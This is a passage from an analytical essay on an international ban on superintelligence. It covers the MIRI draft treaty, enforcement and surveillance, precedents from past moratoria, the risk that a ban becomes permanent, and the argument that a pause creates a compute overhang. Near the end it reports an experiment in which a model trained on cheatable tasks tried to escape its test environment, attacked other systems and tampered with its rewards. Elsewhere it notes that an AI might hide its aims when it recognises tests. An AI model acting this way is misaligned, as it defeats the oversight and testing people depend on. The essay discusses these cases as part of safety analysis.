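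The draft also supports the critics' claim that smaller targets need more intrusive policing. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, using satellite images, sales records and inspections. Finding all the clusters of 16 to 100 H100s could take two years, although the agreement allows 120 days. Useful methods for finding these include sting operations, watching the black market and paying owners to come forward. Scher and colleagues don't expect to register single chips.

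The limits could also tighten without a new treaty. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately lower the training thresholds or the permitted cluster size for thirty days, and the Council could then keep the change in place. This flexibility is sensible if methods improve unexpectedly, but it also means that two governments could extend a rule about data centres to ordinary homes without asking the other members.

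### If the military is exempt

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably resist letting foreign inspectors into their data centres, and a government might exempt them to get a ban passed. Bostrom warns that this exemption would move AI work from civilian companies into the military. The work could then concentrate on destructive uses, with less openness and democratic control. He also expects a greater danger of coups and perhaps less competent work on alignment.

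An exemption for military programmes would let development continue where outsiders are least likely to notice a mistake. Customers, competitors and journalists watch a company that trains a dangerous system, while only a few officials may oversee a secret military programme. If such a programme could build superintelligence, the ban would change who built it without preventing it. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe could reasonably prefer no ban to one with this exemption.

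The problem is greatest when only one country adopts a moratorium, because its government would fear falling behind rivals. Work could also move abroad, as Belrose predicted in the 2023 debate. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American halt would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by the United States and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years. An international agreement that covered armed forces everywhere could remove much of the reason for an exemption, if countries could check on each other.

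The MIRI draft has no general military exemption, but it comes close to one in practice. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. More importantly, inspecting a suspicious site requires the agreement of the whole Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The formal power to demand entry would therefore be weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence in secret, though each could still act on what it learned about the other from spies, satellites and any whistleblowers.

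### Thiel's warning about a world state

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, thinks the fear of catastrophe may be more dangerous than the catastrophe. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, which The New World quotes, he said that people who discuss existential risks should also consider the risk of a "one-world totalitarian state". He thinks world government is the default answer to all such risks, whether from AI, nuclear weapons or the climate.

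Thiel puts this in religious terms. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he described the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, as someone who seeks to dominate the world through a single state. In Thiel's account, quoted in Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, the Antichrist would do this by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering regulation as the remedy. Fortune (2026) reports that Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe now picture the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of safety, ethics and global coordination.

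Thiel's political point doesn't depend on his theology. Frightened people may accept powers they would otherwise refuse, and a ruler could exaggerate a danger to gain those powers. Thiel's world state also resembles Bostrom's 2002 example of permanent stagnation, a regime that stops technological progress and can't be overthrown.

But this argument can't show that any particular fear is mistaken. It would count equally against nuclear weapons treaties. *Fortune* notes that Thiel's description of the Antichrist fits anyone who wants to regulate him. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, people have good reason to be afraid, and they need to ask how to limit the power of whoever enforces a ban.

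By that standard, the MIRI draft is far from a world state. Its central body has no army and depends on two rival governments that can each block its decisions. That rivalry guards against a single ruler but gives everyone else little protection. Other countries could recommend changes to the agreement, but the Council could ignore them. They could leave only by surrendering technology that the two leading members would keep. This difficulty of leaving is the part of the draft that comes closest to what Thiel fears.

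### What nuclear and chemical weapons show

Supporters of a ban reply that governments already control extremely dangerous technologies without watching everyone or searching ordinary homes. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 members. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and regular inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries have declared 97 weapons factories and verifiably destroyed most of them.

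The comparison with nuclear controls works well for a ban enforced at a few hundred large data centres. Inspectors already do similar work, and the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The comparison works less well once the dangerous activity needs little equipment. Making the material for a nuclear bomb still takes a large industrial effort eighty years after the first bomb, but nobody can be sure that building superintelligence will stay as difficult.

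Nuclear controls can also be relatively gentle because the world can survive their failures. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence must not be built even once, so they would consider a ban useless if it let through as many projects as the nuclear treaty has. They acknowledge that past treaties show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures would stop AI.

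Arms control enforcement has also been much harsher on countries that defy it. Israel and the United States reportedly used a computer virus, Stuxnet, to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The United Nations spent much of the 1990s disarming Iraq, and Iraq's resistance to inspections led to a bombing campaign. "No police state" fairly describes what these controls mean for people in compliant countries, but not what enforcement can mean elsewhere. Attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start the kind of war that critics already fear during a long halt.

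Restrictions on research have precedents too. An American law of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens discovered it. Courts have not settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the best-known case, which was against a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works. American export rules also treated encryption as a military technology until 1996. This history suggests that a free country can restrict some research for decades. But the government eventually relaxed the encryption rules, and far more people would want to study general-purpose AI than ever wanted to study hydrogen bombs.

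### Few chip makers and better methods

Another reply is that governments can enforce a ban at a few factories. In 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominated the memory that AI chips need. Governments could control these companies to keep new chips away from illegal projects without monitoring the public.

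This is strong support for a ban in its early years. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a hidden stock would gradually lose its value. The support is weaker over several decades. China already makes some AI chips, and a determined country outside the agreement would have time to build more factories, though without foreign equipment. Smuggling into China is already substantial, at an estimated 100,000 to one million H100s.

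Chip controls also stop mattering if a dangerous system needs very few chips. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, the permitted size of an unregistered cluster would also have to fall by a factor of three each year to keep the same protection. A limit of sixteen H100s would drop below one H100 after three years and would probably reach gaming computers soon afterwards.

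The draft sets its limits below the level it treats as dangerous, which leaves some room before this becomes necessary. Nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would take. Suppose it would take 10²⁷ with today's methods, a thousand times the draft's upper limit. The table shows how long it would be until much smaller runs were enough. "Half as fast" means that improvements that used to take one year take two.

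| Progress in training methods | Until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Until 10²² operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold each year | 6 years | 10 years |
| Half as fast | 13 years | 21 years |
| One-tenth as fast | 63 years | 105 years |

Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, and under the draft their owner would not need registration or approval. On these assumptions, a twenty-year ban can be enforced through data centres only if it cuts the pace of progress at least roughly in half. A century-long ban would have to cut it by about nine-tenths. If the research rules did not slow progress that much, governments would have to monitor home computers or accept that the ban no longer worked.

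The 10²⁷ figure is invented, and nobody can safely extend a trend measured on language models to machines far more intelligent than people. The danger could arrive much earlier or much later. A ban would probably slow research considerably, since scientists could no longer publish freely or test their ideas in large training runs. But progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computing needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Much more efficient methods presumably exist, since people learn from far less data than modern AI does.

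Existing AI could speed up research toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the systems then in use were not obviously capable enough to advance this research much by themselves, but more capable systems have appeared since. If a ban began when AI could do much of this research, inspectors would have to check what people asked existing systems to do, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. They would therefore have to monitor ordinary users, even if nobody could yet build superintelligence at home.

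Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable, and doubt that it is possible. They want to restrict research partly to avoid such monitoring. This is reasonable for a few decades, since it limits tens of thousands of specialists and leaves billions of other people alone. The restrictions can't be relied on forever, because somebody may eventually make the discovery they are meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement may not last as long as it is needed, and that leaders may one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and building superintelligence themselves.

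### Power if nobody stops AI

Supporters of a ban also argue that unrestrained AI threatens freedom more than enforcing a ban would, because a would-be dictator would gain far more power from a superintelligence than from a register of computer chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that if a company learned to control a superintelligence, between one and ten people might command the most powerful technology ever made, with little public oversight. Those people could use it to gain overwhelming economic or military strength and make their rule permanent.

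This reply matters most to people who expect alignment to succeed. If alignment fails, no human will rule the world, and the case for a ban rests on preventing an AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy may see little need for a ban on safety grounds, but still has reason to worry about who would control the resulting AI.

If training methods improved enough that many groups could afford to build superintelligence, no single company would necessarily dominate, though the danger of misuse or war could be greater. If superintelligence stayed expensive, its first owners could gain an enormous lead. A ban therefore compares best with unrestrained AI when superintelligence is expensive to build, which is also when governments can enforce a ban with the least surveillance.

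A temporary ban only postpones the concentration of power unless governments use the time to decide who may control superintelligence and how others can restrain them. A long ban also gives its enforcers time to acquire better tools. Scher and colleagues hope for secure controls built into the chips, and think these controls could take two to five years to develop. They could replace many physical inspections and protect the privacy of people who use data centres. But the draft also allows for switches that would let the Council disable chips remotely. As economies came to depend on AI, the power to turn it off could become a way to coerce a whole country, even if ordinary people were not under surveillance.

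## Whether a temporary stop would end

The governments that enforce a ban would also largely decide when to lift it. For anyone who accepts the impersonal arithmetic, a 1% chance that the ban becomes permanent is as bad as a ten-million-year delay, so that decision matters far more than the ban's planned length.

The difference is smaller on a person-affecting view, but someone who wants a fifteen-year halt for better odds would still lose badly if it lasted sixty years. So a critic who expects a short halt to become a long one can accept everything supporters claim about a short halt and still oppose it.

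### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that lasted

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, gave examples of past moratoria that scientists or governments soon lifted and others that became lasting bans. Those soon lifted were the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms), the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous), and a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. His examples of lasting bans are the 1958 halt to nuclear tests above ground, which became a treaty in 1963, and the restrictions many countries place on cloning people or editing genes that children would inherit.

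Barnett thought an AI ban could join the second group in several ways. Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, or keep extending a temporary one. They could also regulate so strictly that nobody could build advanced AI even though it remained legal, much as American rules have kept nuclear capacity roughly flat since 1990. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date, which is not the same as a permanent ban. He did not find a ban lasting centuries particularly plausible.

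The pause in recombinant DNA research is a good example of a temporary stop that ended. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The American government issued formal guidelines in 1976.

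A government can lift a moratorium and later bring it back, as the United States did with gain-of-function research. It stopped funding some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a review process. In May 2025 it again suspended funding for dangerous work of this kind.

The test ban fits Barnett's second group less neatly than he suggests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, and the nuclear powers then carried out well over a thousand underground tests. France and China didn't sign, and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

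Of Barnett's examples, recombinant DNA is the most like AI in commercial value. The biotechnology company Genentech, founded in 1976, soon had bacteria producing human insulin. The test ban concerned a technology of enormous military value, but the nuclear powers gave up little because they could test underground instead. Cloning a person offers hardly any commercial or military advantage. The lasting bans among these examples therefore took away something that people could replace or didn't much want, which is a reason to doubt that a ban on AI would last as long.

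However, the biologists could agree on precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, while AI researchers have no such agreement. Unlike bacteria, an AI system might behave better because an inspector is watching. So although the rewards for lifting a ban are similar for AI and recombinant DNA, experts would find it harder to agree that lifting a ban on AI was safe.

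Barnett cites Germany as an example of a temporary measure that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended its plans for nuclear power for three months. Parliament then voted for a complete phase-out, and the last reactors closed in April 2023. But Germany had already decided on a phase-out a decade earlier, and the government had postponed it only in 2010. The moratorium became permanent because much of the public had long wanted a phase-out. Barnett expects something similar with AI, where people who fear for their jobs or like the world as it is could prolong a pause that others had designed for safety.

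### How a ban could outlast its reasons

Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary ban by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. The main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, and he doubts that companies could, within decades or perhaps even centuries, prove that this isn't happening. Bostrom thinks rules allowing development once a system meets a safety standard might in theory be better than an outright ban. But he thinks officials would struggle to write the standard precisely enough.

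One of Bostrom's models shows how little tests can establish about a system's risk. In it, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% risk passes nine tests in ten on average and one with a 20% risk passes eight, so a handful of tests can't distinguish them. To rule out a risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 passes in a row. But in the model they run a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, so they run only about 17 as the risk falls from 50% to 1%. Even 300 passes could mislead them if the AI recognised the tests and hid its aims.

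A ban could end gradually. In the discussion under Barnett's essay, a supporter of a moratorium argued that experts could approve particular kinds of AI as they learned to make them safe, while strict rules on everything else stayed in place forever. Barnett didn't object to permanent safety rules, but said that a moratorium normally means nobody builds the technology until it ends. Gradual approval would deliver many benefits of AI sooner. But superintelligence would in effect be banned permanently if regulators never felt sure enough to approve it.

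Even with a good test, the people in charge might keep putting off a launch. One reason Bostrom suggests is that people often care far more about what happens immediately than about what happens later. He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Ordinary impatience would explain the hesitation only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50% a minute. Ten years before a launch, a council might think a 2% risk of catastrophe well worth taking. On the day of the launch, the danger is immediate and most of the benefits are still years off, so the council decides to wait another year, and then faces the same choice again.

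Bostrom's other reason a pause might not end applies even if everyone is consistent. The people who decide may always be people who gain from waiting, because they are neither very old nor very sick. They would personally do best if the launch came in a few decades. By then they will have retired or died, and their healthy successors would also prefer to wait a few decades.

This second mechanism, replacing the council's members, prevents a launch forever only if each new group expects a large improvement in safety soon. In the earlier example, where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, a child with 70 years left did best to wait about fourteen years. A council whose members always had 70 years left would still launch at that point.

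Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay for either reason. He worries more about a single dominant power, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. The Executive Council in the MIRI agreement would come close to being such a body.

Whether a ban ends may also depend on how it began. Bostrom expects a moratorium that officials introduce for practical reasons to be easier to lift than one that a political movement wins by stigmatising the idea of superintelligence. As an example of how long such attitudes can last, Barnett notes that East Germans were still substantially more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians more than thirty years after the Berlin Wall fell. Stigma would help to enforce a ban, because researchers who think a project is shameful are less likely to join it in secret. But it could also prevent a later generation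 from accepting good evidence that AI had become safe.

A long ban would also disperse the people most likely to argue for ending it. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 reply to Barnett and other critics of a pause, predicts that money and talent would move to other industries, so research on AI methods would slow dramatically. It notes that countries building nuclear power plants today still use designs from before 1970. The reply offers this slowdown as a reason to think governments could keep a ban in place without a police state. But the slowdown is also a reason to think the ban would be hard to end, because few companies would gain from lobbying against it and few experts could say whether alignment had improved.

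None of this alone would make a ban permanent. The same reply argues that an institution can survive for a thousand years only if each generation persuades the next to keep it, even in a police state. Barnett thinks people who had lived under a ban for centuries might come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable. If both are right, the most durable ban would be one that people no longer wanted to lift.

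### If competition ends the ban first

A ban could instead end too early. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that governments can delay a technology but can't give it up if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

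They respond to the usual counterexamples. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams produce electricity too. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. They also list restrictions that failed. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs abroad. American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

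Barnett's 2023 essay compares a country that breaks an AI ban to a tax haven. Governments share a strong interest in closing tax havens but keep failing because each haven profits from staying open. A country that developed AI alone might gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Keeping computers expensive would delay AI for only a limited time. If a treaty made hardware eleven times as expensive, and prices then halved every two to three years as they have since 1945, they would return to their original level in about seven to ten years.

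These arguments are convincing about a halt by one company or country. Barnett and colleagues note that inventors often reach the same result independently. Representatives of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876, so the world would still have had the telephone if only one of them had stopped. Bostrom expects a halt by a single leading developer to end when a competitor catches up, which at present would take a few months. He considers this the least likely kind of halt to become permanent. A moratorium by one government could last longer, and an international ban longer still, because a strictly enforced global ban would leave nowhere for development to continue.

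The evidence is less convincing about a global ban. Bell and Gray were both free to work on the telephone, so their example doesn't show what would have happened if every government had forbidden it. Most of the failed restrictions also targeted the spread of existing technologies. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is easier, because innovation in most industries depends on a few cities and doesn't simply move elsewhere when regulation crushes it. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and by the essay's count only the United States and France developed them independently. Drago's *Technocalvinism* also argues that the course of technology isn't fixed and that societies can influence which technologies arrive first.

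In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some governments might be reckless enough to defy a ban, and answer that other countries would have to monitor and enforce it strictly. They expect leaders to do this once they understand the danger. That is plausible for the leaders who sign the treaty, but less so for their successors thirty years later. Those successors would have seen no AI catastrophe, partly because the ban had worked, and might conclude that the danger had never been real.

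A ban might also end because people disliked what enforcing it required. One reader told Barnett that people and governments would almost certainly resume AI development rather than accept totalitarian rule. Barnett thought this too optimistic, since about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. However, even one powerful country with a free press and contested elections would make a global ban difficult to sustain.

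A ban can be at real risk of either collapsing too early or becoming permanent. For example, it might have a 40% chance of collapsing too soon, a 5% chance of never ending, and a 55% chance of ending at a reasonable time. But the two dangers can't both be likely, so a critic who is nearly certain that competition would defeat a ban has little reason to fear that it would last forever.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares expect a ban to end

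*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, differs in structure from the MIRI agreement. A council of fifteen countries would make most decisions by majority vote. The treaty would have no end date, and a conference every three years would review whether it was achieving its purposes.

A majority of the council could raise the limits on computing power. But allowing anyone to build superintelligence would contradict the treaty's purpose, so that change would require an amendment. At least a third of the members would have to agree to consider it, and any single member could then block it. If the council recommended the amendment, members that didn't object within 90 days would count as accepting it. Even with that rule, if 190 countries had joined and each had an independent 1% chance of objecting, the amendment would have about a 15%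 chance of passing.

Yudkowsky and Soares set this high bar to protect the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it, but it would also protect a ban that was no longer needed. Withdrawing would not help a country that wanted to resume development, because the withdrawal terms are as strict as those in the MIRI agreement.

A treaty with no end date can stop working when powerful members abandon it. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up intermediate-range missiles indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia later said it would no longer observe the limits. If an AI treaty ended the same way, the result would probably be a race to build superintelligence, even if alignment had improved in the meantime. A treaty with an end date can also last longer than first agreed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in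 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

The draft treaty contains no agreed condition for resuming development. Yudkowsky and Soares think countries would find it harder to agree on a plan for the future than to agree to stop, so they leave the plan to separate negotiations. Although this makes the treaty easier to sign, it also makes it harder to end, because countries that joined for different reasons would have no shared way to decide that it had achieved its purpose.

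Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred way out is to make people more intelligent. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they write that alignment doesn't look unsolvable to them, but that researchers who think they have solved it can't be relied on to be right. They compare present researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly thought they had learned to make gold. They suggest that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own mistakes so reliably that any method they expected to work would work. They think such people would also be much easier to trust than an AI, because they would have ordinary human brains and emotions.

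*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay in favour of human intelligence amplification, briefly argues that amplification would reduce the danger. Making people less intelligent presumably wouldn't make humanity safer, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were the safest, so making people more intelligent should help. But this argument has a gap, because greater intelligence also helps people build dangerous AI. The argument is stronger during a ban, when enhanced researchers could study alignment without competing in a race.

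Yudkowsky and Soares call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work. They expect it to require many enhanced researchers and years or decades of research. If the enhancement had to begin before birth, the ban would have to last much longer than twenty years. Suppose scientists needed ten years to develop a safe method, the children took twenty-five years to grow up and train, and their research took another fifteen. The ban would then last fifty years. A method that worked on adults could shorten the ban considerably.

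The plan may also require governments to first lift a ban on editing genes that children inherit, which is one of Barnett's examples of a technology under a lasting moratorium. Selecting among embryos is legal in some countries, but it probably offers smaller gains. If the public rejected enhancement for the reasons it has rejected cloning, a permanent ban on enhancement could make the ban on AI permanent too.

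Human enhancement is not a usable condition for ending a ban. The existence of very intelligent people would not show that alignment was solved. Those people would have to say they had solved it, and ordinary officials would have to decide whether to believe them. If ordinary researchers can't tell a real solution from a false one, politicians can't either. Enhanced researchers could earn some trust by making difficult predictions in other fields and being right nearly every time, but the treaty would still need to specify what record was good enough and who would judge it. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that a small group with this much influence might try to seize power.

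They recommend exploring several ways forward that don't rely on AI, and say that people who dislike human enhancement can still support a shutdown. That is fair if the alternative is death within a few years. But their supporters could all agree on starting a ban without agreeing on when to end it.

### How much risk of permanence to accept

A ban can be worth having even if it might never end. The calculation below is this reference's own. It takes an impersonal view and gives an AI catastrophe, or any other permanent disaster, a value of 0, and a future with safe advanced AI a value of 1. The other quantities are:

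- *p*, the chance of an AI catastrophe if development continues now.
- *r*, the chance of an AI catastrophe if development resumes after a stop.
- *h*, the chance of another permanent disaster during the planned length of the stop.
- *s*, the value of a future that never has advanced AI.
- *u*, the chance that the stop never ends.

Going ahead is worth *A* = 1 − *p*. A stop that ends is worth *B* = (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*), because humanity has to survive both the wait and the later launch. A stop that may not end is therefore worth (1 − *u*)*B* + *us*. If *B* is greater than *s*, stopping is better than going ahead when

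*u* < (*B* − *A*)/(*B* − *s*).

Suppose the risk is 50% now and would be 10% after a stop. With *h* at 5%, *B* is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. If a future without advanced AI is worth nothing, the highest acceptable chance that the stop becomes permanent is (0.855 − 0.50)/0.855, or about 42%. The table gives this limit for three levels of risk. The value of *h* in the middle column is close to what Alexander's pessimistic estimate would imply for a thirty-year stop.

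| AI risk now, and after a stop | *h* = 5%, *s* = 0 | *h* = 20%, *s* = 0 | *h* = 5%, *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, falling to 2% | 3% | Going ahead is better | 5% |
| 50%, falling to 10% | 42% | 31% | 64% |
| 95%, falling to 20% | 93% | 92% | Any chance |

Someone who puts the present risk at 10% should oppose a stop unless it is almost certain to end. If the background risk *h* is above about 8%, going ahead is better even if the stop is certain to end. At a present risk of 95%, the chance that the stop would be permanent hardly affects the decision. Going ahead at that risk is worth only 0.05, so if a future without advanced AI is worth 0.3, even a permanent stop is better.

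One reader of Barnett's essay thought that a pause of several decades would be a good bet if it gave even a 20% chance of being 80% sure that AI was safe. If the pause never ended in the other cases, *u* would be 80% and *r* would be 20%. With *h* at 5% and *s* at 0, the bet is good only if the present risk is above about 85%. If the present risk were 50%, *u* would have to be below 34%, so the same pause would be a bad choice.

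The calculation also shows when extending a stop is worthwhile. Suppose a stop has a 10% chance of never ending and would leave a 10% AI risk, while a longer stop would reduce the AI risk to 5%. With the same *h* and *s* as before, the extension is worthwhile only if the chance of never ending stays below about 15%. The true limit is lower because more years of waiting would also add background risk.

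The possibility of early collapse makes the test harder to pass. Let *k* be the chance that a stop breaks down before it has made AI any safer, leaving humanity to face the original risk *p*. The limit on *u* is then (1 − *k*) times the figure in the table. If half of all stops would collapse early, the 42% limit becomes 21%. The limit is lower still if a collapse would leave AI more dangerous than before.

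Nobody has a good estimate of *u*. The 1963 test ban is the oldest lasting ban on Barnett's list, and 63 years of one treaty is almost no evidence about whether another could last for millions. A ban can be permanent in effect even if later generations could always lift it, because some other disaster might come first. Suppose the background risk of such a disaster is 0.1% a year and, once the planned period is over, the ban has a 1% chance of ending each year. The chance that disaster comes before the ban ends is then 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. That is too high for someone who puts the present AI risk at 10%, but easily acceptable to someone who puts it at 50%. If the ban has only a 0.1% chance of ending each year, the chance that disaster comes first is 50%, which is above the 42% limit.

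## Whether a stop would make later AI safer or more dangerous

All these limits are based on the assumption that AI would be less dangerous after a stop than before it. If the danger grew instead, even a short stop could be a mistake.

Nora Belrose's essay for the 2023 debate, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, was the first full case that a pause would make later AI more dangerous. She argued that a pause would deprive alignment researchers of the models they need, make later progress more abrupt, and give the lead to less careful developers.

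### Alignment research without better models

Belrose thinks alignment improves the way other engineering does. Researchers test a system, see what goes wrong, correct it and test again. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no more capable than GPT-4, which she thought companies could already align fairly well. They would have kept working on problems they had mostly solved, without being able to study the problems of stronger systems.

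Her evidence is the period before 2020, which she treats as an accidental pause. Until OpenAI released GPT-3, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued online and ran toy experiments. MIRI led much of the theoretical work and later admitted that it had failed. Progress came once researchers could train large language models on people's ratings of their answers. The comparison is imperfect because researchers in a pause today would still have the models that already exist.

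Belrose also thinks alignment is easier than supporters of a ban believe. She calls a neural network a "white box" because researchers can read and change every number inside it, which nobody can do with a brain. Training calculates how each number affects the system's score, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to improve the score. A secret plan to kill people wouldn't improve the score, so she expects training to remove it. One reader objected that planning and gaining knowledge do improve scores on many tests, so a system could come to value power without anyone intending it.

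Training can reinforce bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. The company used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not go as far in the same simulations.

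Being able to change every number in a network therefore helps only if the score rewards the right things. But the experiment supports Belrose's point about testing, because Anthropic needed a capable model to run it.

### How an overhang builds up

Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to abrupt jumps in ability. When each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use AI they have already tested to help align the next system, and they get many chances to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares also fear that developers will get only one attempt at alignment, but they expect that problem with or without a pause.

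A halt could cause such a jump by creating an overhang. Suppose governments forbid larger training runs for five years but leave chips and research alone. By Belrose's figure, the computing a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. The example also assumes, using the estimate behind the MIRI draft, that better training methods cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year.

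1. After five years, hardware has doubled twice, so the same money buys 4 times as many operations.
2. Methods have improved threefold five times, so each operation achieves 3⁵, or 243, times as much.
3. A developer with an unchanged budget can now use 4 × 243, or 972, times as much "effective computing", which means computing adjusted for better methods.
4. Without the halt, developers would have gained this at a rate of about fourfold a year. After it, they can take the whole gain in one training run.

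If each generation of models normally uses ten times the effective computing of the last, the first model after the halt would be about three generations ahead of the last one before it, and nobody would have tested the two generations in between. The jump would be larger if companies kept building data centres during the halt.

The result changes a great deal when governments restrict more than training. The table uses the same five years and the same growth rates.

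| What the halt restricts | Gain from hardware | Gain from methods | Jump when it ends | Normal progress released at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 4 | 243 | 972 | 5 years |
| Training and better chips | None | 243 | 243 | 4 years |
| Training, with research at half speed | 4 | 16 | 62 | 3 years |
| Training, with research at one-tenth speed | 4 | 1.7 | 7 | 17 months |
| Training and better chips, with research at one-tenth speed | None | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5 months |

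Belrose focuses on hardware because most proposals in 2023 left it out. At these rates, though, research matters much more. Stopping all chip improvement removes only one of the five years, while slowing research to a tenth of its pace removes most of them. The top row is also somewhat exaggerated, since researchers who can't run large experiments would probably find better methods more slowly.

The overhang is therefore a strong objection to a halt on training alone and a weak one to the MIRI draft, which also restricts chips and research. But Belrose considers alignment and capability research almost inseparable, and points out that some of the best alignment methods also made models more useful. If she is right, limits that slow capability research to a tenth of its speed will slow alignment research too, and AI may be little safer when the halt ends.

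Belrose argues that even if governments lifted a halt in stages, the computing power that developers could legally use would grow faster than it would have without a pause. In the example, catching up over five years means growth of nearly sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold. Governments could hold growth to fourfold, but legal AI would then stay five years behind what was possible, and they would have to enforce limits indefinitely. She also doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule once the end of the pause became a partisan issue.

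Existing models would also become more capable during the halt, even if nobody trained new ones. A language model often does better when it can produce many answers and check them against each other, and cheaper chips make this affordable.

### When the work moves elsewhere

Belrose's prediction that work would move to illegal laboratories and other countries assumes that a global pause is unlikely. An illegal laboratory could rent chips abroad over the internet, and a researcher could join a foreign company without leaving home. Governments outside the pause could overtake the countries inside it, and would probably spend more to do so. Safety researchers in the paused countries might need official permission for their experiments, and Belrose compares the resulting delay to the way drug regulation slows medicine.

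As foreign rivals caught up, pressure would also grow to lift the pause quickly, and the government would then release the overhang all at once.

Whether a pause reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on how likely it is that less careful developers would build advanced AI first, and on how much more dangerous their AI would be. Suppose the risk is 30% without a pause, 15% with a pause that holds, and 50% if less careful developers get ahead. The pause then reduces the overall risk only if the chance of their getting ahead is below (30 − 15)/(50 − 15), or about 43%. If their AI were 90% likely to cause a catastrophe, that chance would have to be below 20%.

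Supporters of a ban reply, with good reason, that a country gains nothing by winning a race to build something that kills its own people. A government that understood this would not be tempted to cheat. However, the governments and researchers most likely to break a pause are those who don't believe the warning, so any project that continued would probably be more reckless than average. A strict global ban would leave fewer places to do the work than a national one, but those could be the most reckless. A military exemption would have a similar effect within a single country.

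Companies make the same calculation about their rivals. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training if its models became more powerful than it could control. The explanation Axios quotes begins with one developer pausing alone to put safety measures in place.

### A pause before AGI or after it

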